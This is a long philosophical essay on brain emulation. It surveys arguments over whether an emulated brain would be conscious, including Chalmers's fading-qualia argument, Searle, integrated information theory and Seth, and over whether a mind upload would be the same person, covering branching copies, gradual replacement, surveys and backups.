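Suppose a laboratory has emulated a woman's brain so accurately that the emulation does only what she might have done. If she would have complained of a headache, the emulation complains of one too. This does not show that it has a headache, because the laboratory copied whatever made her complain, and the emulation would complain whether or not it felt anything. Asking it harder questions would not help, since it would answer them as she would. Examining its emulated neurons would not settle the matter either, because they would show the same activity that goes with pain in her.

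We can't feel another person's headache, but it is reasonable to assume that other people feel pain as we do because they have the same kind of brain. An emulation has the organisation of a human brain but not its material, so we need a reason to think that the material doesn't matter before we extend the assumption to it.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends a "principle of organizational invariance" in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the other components and on the inputs. According to the principle, two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences if they are in corresponding states and the description is detailed enough to fix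 everything they are disposed to do. Chalmers intends this as a law of nature, like gravity, and accepts that we can imagine a perfect functional copy that feels nothing.

Strange examples do little to settle whether the law holds. Ned Block, another philosopher, imagined the population of China playing the part of the brain's neurons and found it bizarre that this would create a group mind. Chalmers replies that a mass of neurons does create a mind, even though that seems just as bizarre.

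### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

To get past this stand-off, Chalmers uses a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Other writers use it to argue that a person could survive becoming a machine, but he uses it only to ask about experience. The argument runs:

1. Assume that a silicon robot with exactly the same organisation as a conscious man has no experiences.
2. Replace one of the man's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals around it into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back again.
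3. Replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly. Continue until no neurons are left, at which point the man's brain is the same as the robot's.
4. His organisation stays the same at every stage, so his behaviour does too.
5. He had experiences at the start and, by assumption, has none at the end. They must either vanish at a single swap or fade over many.
6. Both are implausible, so the assumption was probably wrong, and the robot has experiences.

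If experience vanished at a single step as chips replaced neurons one by one, surgeons could turn it on and off by swapping one neuron and its chip. They could then replace the parts of that neuron in the same way, until a few molecules made the difference between a rich experience and none. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this, and that any cut-off, such as 50 per cent or 25 per cent of the neurons, would be arbitrary.

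To show what is wrong with fading, he describes a man called Joe, who is about halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. The original man would have seen bright red and yellow uniforms and had a throbbing headache. Joe sees pale pink and murky brown and feels a slight twinge. But Joe has the original's organisation, so he still admires the bright uniforms and complains about his head. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. When experience fades in ordinary life, for instance as people fall asleep, their abilities fade too, and they don't normally insist that they are wide awake.

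Chalmers allows that experience could decline gradually, but argues that people partway through the decline would be too strange to believe in. His argument therefore differs from the old puzzle it might resemble, in which a single grain of sand must be a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

Chalmers also has a version with a switch. Suppose that the robot sees blue where the man sees red, and that the replacement is divided into ten equal stages. The change from red to blue is too large to consist of ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. Surgeons now install the silicon circuit for that stage in the man's head as a backup, with a switch between it and his own neurons. When they flip the switch back and forth, the colour he sees in the apple in front of him changes and changes back, but he notices nothing. Chalmers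 originally thought this argument was stronger than the one about fading, but he now prefers the fading argument, according to Mogensen (2025) in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

### Whether Joe could be so badly wrong

Searle imagined the process from the inside and came to a different conclusion. His patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in the patient's brain for this realisation to occur. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported the belief that he could see, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did. Anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on what goes on in the brain should accept this reply, and Searle's patient would then have to be more like Joe, who believes that nothing has changed.

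But real people can be as wrong as Joe. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, a condition called Anton syndrome. Chalmers says that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. Mogensen reports Block's objection that Joe's ability to observe his own experience has failed completely, which it is natural to call a fault. Saying that Joe has no fault because his organisation is normal assumes that only organisation matters, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

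Anyone who doubts that the robot is conscious already thinks that a system can sincerely report experiences it doesn't have, so they need a reason to trust Joe's reports. Chalmers answers that nobody is inside the robot to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a conscious person, and conscious people are generally right about vivid experiences when they pay attention. All the evidence for that generalisation comes from people with brains made of neurons. It may well extend to Joe, but no one has been able to check.

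Mogensen looks for a way to avoid both fading and sudden loss. Suppose that a vivid experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H₂O. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern, but makes it less and less clear that the pattern still counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether it is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is certainly not a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he certainly doesn't have a fainter one, so he is not a conscious man who mistakes pink for red.

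Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, Joe's experience vanishes at one particular swap. Mogensen finds such a sudden disappearance less absurd than Chalmers does. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing less hard on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, whatever carries an experience in the brain might degrade gradually without making the experienced world any dimmer.

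This defence relies on two disputed claims. If surgeons replaced only the neurons for vision, and the rest of the brain went on producing conscious hearing and touch, Joe would be blind without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen has to hold that those other neurons produce experience only as part of a brain-wide pattern, which some neuroscientists dispute. He also has to hold that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find that hard to accept, although the gradual evolution of people from single cells is a good reason to expect some. Even if Mogensen is right about all this, he has removed an argument for the conscious robot without giving any reason to think that neurons are necessary.

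### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

The biologist Johannes Jaeger, who with colleagues argued that no algorithm can capture an animal's sense of relevance, objects to the second step. In *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in Vienna in February 2026, he compares gradual replacement with the Ship of Theseus, whose rotting planks the Athenians replaced one by one. A new plank can do exactly what the old one did because its shape and place in the design are fixed, but a neuron has no such fixed job. It grows, rebuilds itself, and responds differently depending on its history, its neighbours and the chemicals around it.

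Researchers who describe a neuron as a device that turns incoming spikes into outgoing ones are choosing the features they can measure and want to explain. Jaeger thinks that Chalmers and Moravec mistake this description for the neuron itself. He calls this "the fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a phrase from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Jaeger adds that surgeons cannot switch off a living brain for repairs the way shipwrights can put a ship in dry dock. Each swap would take time, and the mind might be lost during one of them.

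Chalmers had already considered the possibility that silicon cannot do what neurons do. His principle would survive, because it applies only to systems that have the same organisation. If other brain cells, such as glia, contribute to that organisation, the surgeons have to replace those too. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, whom Mogensen cites, have questioned whether anything without living brain cells could have the same fine-grained organisation as a brain. If nothing could, Chalmers's principle might be true but would give no reason to think an emulation could be conscious.

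Jaeger is clearly right that a chip that handled only spikes would be a poor substitute for a neuron, since neurons also signal in other ways. This shows that a replacement would have to do more, but it doesn't rule out an adequate one. He goes further and argues that no finite list could contain everything a neuron might do. But an emulation doesn't need such a list, just as it doesn't need a list of everything that might be relevant to an animal.

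Jaeger, building on Rosen's account of living organisation, answers that a cell continually remakes its own rules. But a program can follow this process one moment at a time, as it can with Rosen's loops. Jaeger also says that cells obey the known laws of physics and that their behaviour depends on their history. But past events can affect a cell's present behaviour only through traces they have left in the cell or its surroundings, and a sufficiently detailed emulation would include those traces.

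Jaeger challenges his opponents to carry out the swaps and show that he is wrong. The experiment would be a valuable test of whether the patient's brain kept working, but it would not show whether the patient still had experiences. If the chips worked, the patient would say that everything looked the same as before, and Chalmers and his critics already agree on that.

### Simulated storms

In 1980 Searle made an objection that applies however accurate the copy is. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so he saw no reason to think that simulating a mind would create one. His best-known example is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, receives questions in Chinese characters, and follows the rules to produce perfect answers without understanding any of it. Since a computer only follows rules of this kind, Searle concluded that running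 a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle also applied the argument to something close to brain emulation. In this version, the man operates the valves in a network of water pipes, with one valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought there was still no understanding, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's signals but not the brain's power to cause a mind. He considered that power biological, like the stomach's power to digest food.

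Chalmers reaches the Chinese room by changing the replacement argument so that tiny people, instead of chips, do the neurons' jobs. Each person then takes over the work of more neurons, keeping written records for them, until one person is doing all the work. If experience survives every step, something in the room has experiences at the end. It needn't be the person following the rules, who only keeps the process going, so the fact that he understands nothing doesn't settle whether the room contains experiences.

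The comparison with rain assumes that simulating consciousness, like simulating rain, doesn't produce the real thing. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, point out that consciousness might instead be like a calculator. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 really does get 5, because adding is a matter of organisation and the simulation has that organisation. A simulation of rain lacks the water that rain needs. We would have to know what experience consists of to tell which of these an emulated brain resembles.

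Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to distinguish more exactly between simulating a brain, realising its organisation and duplicating it. In their terms, a computer *simulates* a brain if an observer can interpret its states as standing for the brain's states. It *realises* the brain's organisation only if changing one of those states changes what happens next in the machine, as it would in the brain. A film of neural activity fails this test because altering one frame has no effect on the next. A machine could pass it without being a *duplicate*, which would also have to be made of the same material.

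Kanai and Ma then prove that if experience depends only on this internal organisation, any machine that realises the organisation has the same experiences as the brain. They acknowledge that the proof is almost immediate given their definitions and this assumption, and it doesn't establish that an emulation would be conscious. But it does show that a critic who objects that "it is only a simulation" still has to say what the emulation lacks. Searle says it lacks the brain's causal powers, but that answer leaves open which powers matter and how anyone could tell whether a machine had them.

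### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a much more specific answer. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it by starting from features he thinks every experience has, such as being a single whole, and asking what kind of physical system could have them. He concluded that the system's parts must affect one another so thoroughly that dividing it in any way would lose some of its causal structure. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much would be lost.

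A toy system that Kanai and Ma describe can illustrate the idea. It has two memory cells, *x* and *y*, each containing 0 or 1. Imagine that a lamp lights whenever *x* is 1. At each step:

new *x* = old *y*
new *y* = old *x*, flipped if someone is pressing a button

If both cells start at 0 and someone presses the button once, the lamp lights on every second step until the next press. A second device has a separate pair of cells for each step. Each pair sets the next, and no signal travels backwards. Its lamp does exactly what the first device's lamp does for as many steps as it has pairs of cells.

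A simplified version of the IIT calculation distinguishes the two devices. We replace the influence of one part on another, in one direction, with a coin toss. In the two-cell device, replacing the influence of *x* on *y* makes the new value of *y* random. The chance of reaching the correct next state drops from 1 to ½, a loss of one bit of information. Replacing the influence of *y* on *x* also loses one bit, so we can't divide the device without losing information. In the longer device, later cells don't influence earlier ones, so blocking that direction loses nothing. Calculating Φ itself is far more elaborate, but any device whose signals only travel forwards gets a value of zero. Proponents of IIT therefore hold that two devices can behave identically even though only one of them has any experience, however slight.

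Ordinary computers contain loops, but their parts are not connected much like those of a brain. Two emulated neurons may be strongly connected in the program, while the memory cells that store their values have no direct effect on each other. Instead, a processor reads the values, calculates new ones and writes them back. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would therefore break down into many small parts with hardly any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it was running. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

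*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applied IIT to pairs of systems built from simple on–off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that perfectly simulated the other. According to IIT, the two differed in experience, whatever the simulated system did. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might even simulate the neurons in a person's brain without having that person's experiences. The calculations cover very small systems, and they assume IIT rather than test it.

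Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, used a version of gradual replacement to argue against IIT in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The argument starts with a brain of chips that has the same causal structure as a human brain, which supporters of IIT would accept as conscious. Engineers then let each chip take over the work of a neighbour, until one processor does everything. According to IIT, almost all the experience has gone by the end, although the system never stops describing vivid colours. Tononi and his colleagues can accept this, since they already think that systems can behave alike without having the same experiences. They are also less troubled by a sudden loss than Chalmers is, because in IIT experience belongs to whichever set of parts has the highest Φ, and a small change can break up that set.

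IIT is harder to test because, if two devices behave identically, no experiment that relies on behaviour or reports can show that only one of them has experiences. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into a general objection to theories like IIT. Kanai and Ma don't think the objection helps the functionalist much, because a functionalist can also distinguish the two devices by how they work inside. For example, holding *y* at 1 requires fixing a single cell in the two-cell device, but one cell for every step in the longer device. So a functionalist could agree with IIT about these devices and still disagree about brain emulation.

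That disagreement concerns which parts of a computer to count. Supporters of IIT examine transistors and other hardware components. Kanai and Ma suggest that the relevant parts could be combinations of these, such as the circuits and memory that together emulate one neuron. The emulation might then have a rich causal structure at that larger scale, even if the hardware looks fragmented at a smaller one. In IIT, only the scale with the highest Φ counts. If that rule is false, which Kanai and Ma do not claim, a conventional computer might support experience at more than one scale.

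### Life, metabolism and electrical rhythms

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In his wider work, he describes the brain as an organ for keeping the body alive. It constantly predicts and adjusts the heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, and he thinks moods and emotions are what this regulation feels like. The regulation continues down to single cells, which must keep taking in energy and rebuilding themselves to survive. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an interview with Seth, gives the example of neurons that interact directly with metabolism, so a complete brain simulation would have to simulate metabolism too.

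An emulation could include metabolism, for example by tracking each cell's glucose and oxygen and making neurons fail when these run out. But calculating a cell's energy supply does not keep anything alive, just as simulating rain does not make anything wet. If experience depends on an organism actually maintaining itself, making the software more accurate would not give the emulation experiences.

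Functionalists reply that if metabolism matters only through its effects on neurons, an emulation can reproduce those effects. If it matters in some further way, two brains could process every signal identically but differ in experience because only one burned glucose. The person whose brain didn't burn glucose would describe the same colours and pains as the other person, and believe the description. Seth could accept this consequence, or he could use Mogensen's defence, which works for any theory that requires living tissue.

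It is also hard to say exactly which feature of life matters. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Kleiner supports taking the biological view seriously but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, a machine might have them without being alive. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He told Nautilus that he does not think simulating a brain on present computers amounts to building a conscious system, but added that he might be wrong.

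Godfrey-Smith also connects minds with living cells, but he emphasizes the brain's electrical activity as a whole. In *Metazoa* (2020), he discusses slow rhythms that spread across many cells, alongside the spikes that pass from one neuron to the next. A program can calculate these rhythms, but they don't occur in the computer's own circuits. In his view, a machine that only represents this activity lacks part of what a mind is.

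The answer depends on whether the rhythms affect neurons. If they change when neurons fire, they are part of the brain's causal organisation, and an emulation that ignored them would be inaccurate as well as possibly unconscious. If they have no effect on neurons, they can't affect what people say about their experiences, and it is hard to see how anyone could discover that experience depended on them. Functionalists take this as a reason to think that only the rhythms' effects matter for experience. Their opponents can reply that experience may be the physical rhythm itself, regardless of how it affects speech.

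### What brain-like hardware would change

Engineers could give each emulated neuron its own physical circuit, with connections like those in the brain, instead of using a general-purpose processor. The robot in Chalmers's argument has hardware of this kind. The table compares this hardware with a conventional computer, assuming that both reproduce the brain's behaviour perfectly.

| View | What experience depends on | On a conventional computer | On brain-like chips |
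|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Fine-grained causal organisation | Conscious | Conscious |
| Searle | The brain's causal powers | Not conscious just from running the program | Conscious only if the chips share those powers |
| IIT | Physical cause-and-effect structure | Almost no experience | Conscious if the structure is close enough to the brain's |
| Godfrey-Smith | Living cells and large-scale electrical activity | Very doubtful | Less doubtful if the chips produce the same rhythms |
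| Seth | Being a living organism | Unlikely | More plausible, especially in a life-like machine |
| Jaeger | An organisation that makes and maintains itself | Not conscious | Not conscious unless the hardware can build itself |

Brain-like chips would answer the objection from IIT most directly. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are, and it gives biology no further role. Chips that generated real electrical rhythms would also answer part of Godfrey-Smith's concern. They would do little to answer Jaeger, who thinks today's metals and silicon are probably too rigid to support life. But even he doesn't insist on human biology, and he expects that minds could exist in very different chemistries.

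Philosophers are divided on whether anything non-biological could be conscious. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran among academic philosophers, about a third favoured functionalism about consciousness, the most popular view. Roughly two in five accepted or leaned towards the claim that some future AI systems will be conscious. The question was not about brain emulations, which would resemble human brains much more closely than most AI systems do.

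Chandaria and colleagues showed how much such judgements depend on the choice of theory. They built a model that combines someone's confidence in each kind of theory with evidence about a particular system, and applied it to current language models. The probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions they entered. They warn that these figures illustrate the effect of the assumptions and are not a measured range. People would have less to dispute about an emulation's behaviour and computation, but those who disagreed about whether hardware or being alive matters to consciousness could still reach very different probabilities.

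## Whether the copy would be the same person

Suppose the copy of the woman's brain is conscious. It wakes with her memories, asks for her husband and complains of her headache. It might still be a new person who mistakes the woman's past for its own.

A copy could be "the same" person in two senses. It is qualitatively identical to the original if the two are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. On his account of consciousness, the twin has the same kind of experiences as he does. But if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. A brain's organisation could therefore determine what a copy feels without determining whether the copy is the original person.

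### Four views of survival

On the psychological view, a later person is you if your memories, intentions and character lead to theirs through a chain of causes. The view requires a chain because memories fade. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid described a brave officer who remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person simply meant having direct memories of the earlier person's life, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Psychological theorists avoid this contradiction by requiring only overlapping links, such as the general's memories of being the officer and the officer's memories of being the boy.

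On the biological view, you survive only if your living brain or body does. A third view requires physical continuity, meaning that a material thing lasts through its changes, whether or not it is alive.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called Relation R, rather than identity. In ordinary life each person has only one future self, so nobody has to choose between the two. But copying could produce someone who has Relation R to the original without being the same person.

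The table applies these views to three procedures. The first slices and scans a preserved brain, which destroys it. The second scans the brain without harming it, which Chalmers thought no technology foreseeable at the time could do. The third gradually replaces the brain, neuron by neuron.

| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the original alive | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
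| Psychological | You survive | The original and the upload both qualify, so the view needs a rule for branching | You survive |
| Biological | You die | You are the original, and the upload is someone new | You die when too little living tissue is left |
| Physical continuity | You die | You are the original, and the upload is someone new | You survive if the process is slow enough |
| Parfit | About as good as ordinary survival | What matters continues in both | About as good as ordinary survival |

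On the biological view, a person is a whole organism rather than a brain, so he may be able to survive the gradual replacement of his brain if his body stays alive. A man with an artificial heart is still the same organism, and someone who holds this view might say the same of a man with an artificial brain. If the process ended with a program running in a computer and no body, no organism would be left, so on this view he would not have survived.

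### When one person becomes two

Suppose a laboratory scans and destroys the brain of a woman, A, and runs the scan on two machines. The resulting people, B and C, both remember A's childhood and intend to finish the book she was reading. On the psychological view, each of them seems to be A. But if B is A and C is A, then B is C, which is false because B could be talking to a friend while C sleeps. At most one of them can be A, and since both are equally continuous with her, there is no reason to pick one over the other.

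The problem doesn't depend on computers. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) points out that doctors and families say the patient survived. Parfit discussed an imaginary operation in which both halves survive, each in a separate body.

One answer is that neither B nor C is A. This is consistent with the logic of identity, but it means that A dies because both machines worked. On a psychological theory of identity, she would have survived if the second machine had failed.

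Closest-continuer theories hold that you survive as whichever later being is most closely related to you, so long as it has no equal rival. If your original brain is still alive, you survive as the person who has it. If the scan destroyed your brain and the laboratory made only one upload, you survive as that upload. Your survival can then depend on events that have no physical effect on you. If the scan destroys A's brain, upload B wakes at noon, and a technician in another building starts a second upload, C, an hour later, B may stop being A at one o'clock without noticing any change. Chalmers expects some people to find this unacceptable.

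The philosopher David Lewis proposed that there were two people all along. On his view, B and C shared A's body and thoughts before the scan, as two roads can share a stretch before they divide. Each survives as exactly one person, so no contradiction arises. But the number of people in the scanner then depends on what the laboratory does afterwards. If it makes a million copies, a million people were in the scanner. Lewis answered that we ordinarily count people by how many are distinct at a given moment, so we would still say that one person was there. That makes the view easier to state, but it is still odd that a decision next year could add to the number of people here today.

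Parfit argues that A is not the same person as B or C, but she has Relation R to both, so the prospect of waking as both should worry her no more than the prospect of waking as one.

Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley have each defended a closely related view, called branching identity. Cerullo holds that consciousness continues wherever psychological structure does, even in several branches at once. On his view, if a scan leaves the brain unharmed, the original person continues in both the brain and the upload, and neither has a better claim to be that person. The brain and the upload don't continue each other, just as two sisters can have the same mother without being each other's mother.

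Strictly speaking, numerical identity cannot branch. Defenders of branching identity must either use "identity" in a looser sense or accept Parfit's conclusion in different words. Their view still has an advantage over closest-continuer theories, because it makes whether B continues A depend only on how B came from A. It gains this advantage by giving up the assumption that a person has a single future. Much else depends on that assumption, such as who owns A's house.

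An essay published by the Carboncopies Foundation identifies a weakness in how people usually judge the case where the original stays alive. The upload feels that the procedure worked, while the original wakes in her old body and says that it failed. Most people believe the original, although both are equally sincere. But the original can report only that *she* hasn't moved, which the upload does not deny. Her report doesn't rule out that the upload is also a continuation of the woman who agreed to the scan.

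### Chalmers's arguments for and against

Chalmers lays out one argument for pessimism about uploading and one for optimism. The pessimistic one imagines that a laboratory uploaded Dave yesterday without harming him, so that there are now two people, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends, and natural to explain this by saying that BioDave is Dave. The argument continues:

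1. If Dave's brain survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because it is hard to see how destroying one man's brain could turn a different man into him. Closest-continuer theorists reject the premise because they think removing a rival can change who counts as the same person. Chalmers thinks optimists would do better to say that Dave splits. On this view, Dave survives as both men in the sense that matters, though he is strictly identical to neither. The drawback is that DigiDave's claim to the house begins to look as good as BioDave's.

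The optimistic argument starts with gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace another 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job, until after 100 months no neurons remain:

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's.
2. So Dave after 100 months is the original Dave.
3. Doing the same thing in hours, minutes or seconds should make no difference in principle.
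4. So Dave would also survive if surgeons replaced everything at once.

A pessimist can compare the first two steps to the heap-of-sand puzzle. Dave's survival might come in degrees, or there might be a stretch in the middle where the question of whether he survives has no answer. Parfit thought it was an "empty" question to ask for an exact verdict on such intermediate cases. Chalmers replies that if gradual replacement slowly kills Dave, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us.

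The reply that the body already replaces its own molecules is weaker than it sounds, because this ordinary turnover exchanges living tissue for more living tissue. A biological theorist can accept it and still object to silicon. The reply works much better against someone who thinks that replacing parts is fatal in itself.

Chalmers strengthens the case by supposing that Dave stays awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt his stream of consciousness, so a single stream continues from beginning to end. Chalmers takes this as very strong grounds for saying that Dave remains the same person. An unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival if people survive general anaesthesia. It may not be enough either. If a stream could divide without a break, each branch would be continuous with the original, but they would not both be identical to it.

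Since the two arguments reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them must be unsound. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply to the second is that the intermediate stages matter, because passing through them preserves something that jumping straight to the end loses. He leans towards optimism and would be happy to upload gradually, but says he would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain.

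### Whether speed and distance matter

Wiley and Koene think preferring the gradual method is a mistake. To make the comparison fair, they assume that both methods produce the same physical object, a perfectly working brain made of artificial neurons. They then link the two methods through a third, in which devices placed beside the neurons replace them all at once when someone flips a switch.

They first compare this instant replacement with scanning and copying, which differs mainly in where the new brain is. In instant replacement, each new part is a few thousandths of a millimetre from the old one, while a scanned and copied brain might be across the room or light years away. It would be arbitrary to say that people survive a move of 90 centimetres but not one of 95.

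They make the same argument about speed. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days for a human brain. At a million a second it would take about a day, and at a billion a second less than 90 seconds. If no particular distance and no particular speed separates survival from death, people survive all the procedures or none of them. A biological theorist could accept every step of this argument and conclude that all the procedures are fatal.

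The philosophers Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi also treat the two methods alike, but they are pessimistic about both. They object that an ordinary physical object follows a continuous path through space. If your mind went from your skull to a computer across town, it would have to get there without passing through the space between. Only information travels between them, and a technician could send the same information to several computers. They think exactly the same problems arise when the replacement is gradual.

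Their objection is powerful if a person is a particular physical object. A psychological theorist can reply that only the causal influence of your memories and character has to reach the computer, and that it travels there by a continuous route through the cables. A technician could send it to several places, which brings back the branching problem but doesn't show that sending it to one place would fail.

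Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that preferring the gradual method is rational. A car that gets a new part every year is still the same car. If mechanics threw away every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, the owner would drive home in a different car. Weber attributes the difference to "immanent causation", the process by which an object's earlier states bring about its later ones, rather than to speed itself. A rock is here today largely because it was here yesterday. If Michelangelo's statue crumbled and someone rebuilt it from the same dust, the result would be a replica, because the statue had not kept itself in existence.

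In gradual replacement, a new artificial neuron works alongside biological ones for a long time, and together they produce the brain's next state. By the time the last biological neurons are replaced, the artificial ones are already part of a brain that has been running continuously. In instant replacement, the two kinds never work together. The artificial neurons may have monitored the biological ones for months beforehand, but they were not part of the brain during that time.

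Weber also rejects the idea that identical end products must have the same identity. If a perfect duplicate of your future self formed by chance on a distant planet, with no causal connection to you, nobody would think it was you.

His account explains why speed might matter without setting an exact limit on neurons replaced per second. Neurons affect one another within thousandths of a second. If surgeons replaced a brain over an hour, the old and new parts would interact an enormous number of times, so an hour should be nearly as safe as a year. If they did it within a millionth of a second, the parts would hardly interact at all. Some cases in between would be unclear, as they are for cars. But the account only helps someone who already believes that people persist in the way cars and statues do. A psychological theorist can agree that the owner has a new car and still ask why that should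 matter to a person whose memories, plans and affections have all continued.

### What philosophers and practitioners believe

PhilPapers also asked philosophers about uploading directly in its 2020 survey. Its *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of just over 1,000 philosophers who answered, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27 per cent "survival". The other 18 per cent gave answers such as "undecided" or "no fact of the matter". PhilPapers gave the question to a random sixth of participants and let others answer it if they wished. The volunteers don't seem to have distorted the result much, because those who received the question at random were divided in nearly the same way.

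The wording leaves open whether the emulation is conscious, whether the replacement is sudden or gradual, and whether it could happen more than once. A philosopher who thinks computers can't feel anything would answer "death" without considering identity. A question in the same survey about a teletransporter, which rebuilds a person's body from new matter, partly avoids this problem because the result is a living human being. The split on that question was much closer, with 40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival. Doubts about machine consciousness may explain some of the difference.

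People's answers to such questions also depend on their view of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67 per cent of those who favoured a psychological view said that teletransportation was survival and 22 per cent said it was death. Among those who favoured a biological view, 12 per cent said it was survival and 70 per cent said it was death.

People who work in biostasis, the preservation of human bodies and brains for possible revival, are far more optimistic. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 of them to complete a questionnaire and received 22 replies. Sixteen (73 per cent) at least leaned towards thinking that whole-brain emulation would be genuine revival with continuity of experience. Five leaned towards or firmly held the opposite view, and one was unsure.

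These 22 people were not a random sample. The researchers recruited them through a conference and their own contacts, and people rarely work in a field they think is hopeless. Even if the sample had been random, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 50 and 90 per cent. Respondents had to imagine an emulation done as well as possible, on brain-like hardware if necessary, which removed some of the usual reasons for doubt. "Mostly or fully expect" was a single answer, so the results don't show how many of the 13 people who chose it felt certain. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves answered on behalf of someone they knew who had signed up.

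Another survey, Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, came closer to Parfit's question by asking people how much they would care. Of its respondents, 43 per cent claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey calls this baffling and asks whether they would really accept a 1 per cent risk of dying now to spare their distant upload the same risk.

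Surveys like these show which theories people hold and which practices they might tolerate. If most people regard uploading as death, few will volunteer and courts may hesitate to let an upload inherit. But surveys can't show whether anyone would survive uploading. Questioning the uploads would be as poor a test of identity as of experience. One of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be troubled to learn what it was. If mainly enthusiasts chose to upload, nearly every upload would report that the procedure had worked.

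### Backups, pauses, edits and merges

People could save, stop, alter and combine emulations much like other files. Our ideas of death, promises and responsibility developed for beings to whom none of this can happen.

Suppose an emulated woman makes a backup on 1 January. On 1 March a fire destroys the computer she runs on, and a technician starts the backup. For her friends, this is much like the return of a friend with amnesia, since the person they meet has no memory of the past two months. But the woman who was alive on 28 February had more to fear than amnesia, because the backup continued the person she had been in January, and nothing she thought or did after that could affect it.

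On the branching view, she was a separate branch and the fire killed her. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth holds that identity consists mainly in memories. As McKenzie and colleagues explain, that could make it permissible to delete a branch in some circumstances, provided the memories persist. On this view, if she had a backup from an hour before the fire, her death would amount to losing an hour of memories. If the backup were twenty years old, the restored woman would not remember her teenage children. Death would be a matter of degree, and people would have a strong reason to make backups often.

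A sedative can make a patient forget an operation, but the patient's brain still carries on from those minutes in many ways besides memory. Nothing carries on from the last two months of the woman in the fire. This difference weakens the argument that she loses nothing worse than the patient does, even though few patients regard the minutes they will forget as the last of their lives.

Pausing is easier to accept. Surgical patients survive something similar when cooling stops the electrical activity in their brains, and Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. An emulation that stops for a century and then resumes with its next thought seems comparable. But a pause that nobody ends has the same result as death, even though no one has destroyed anything and the person could in principle come back. A legal system would have to decide when failing to restart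 someone counts as killing them.

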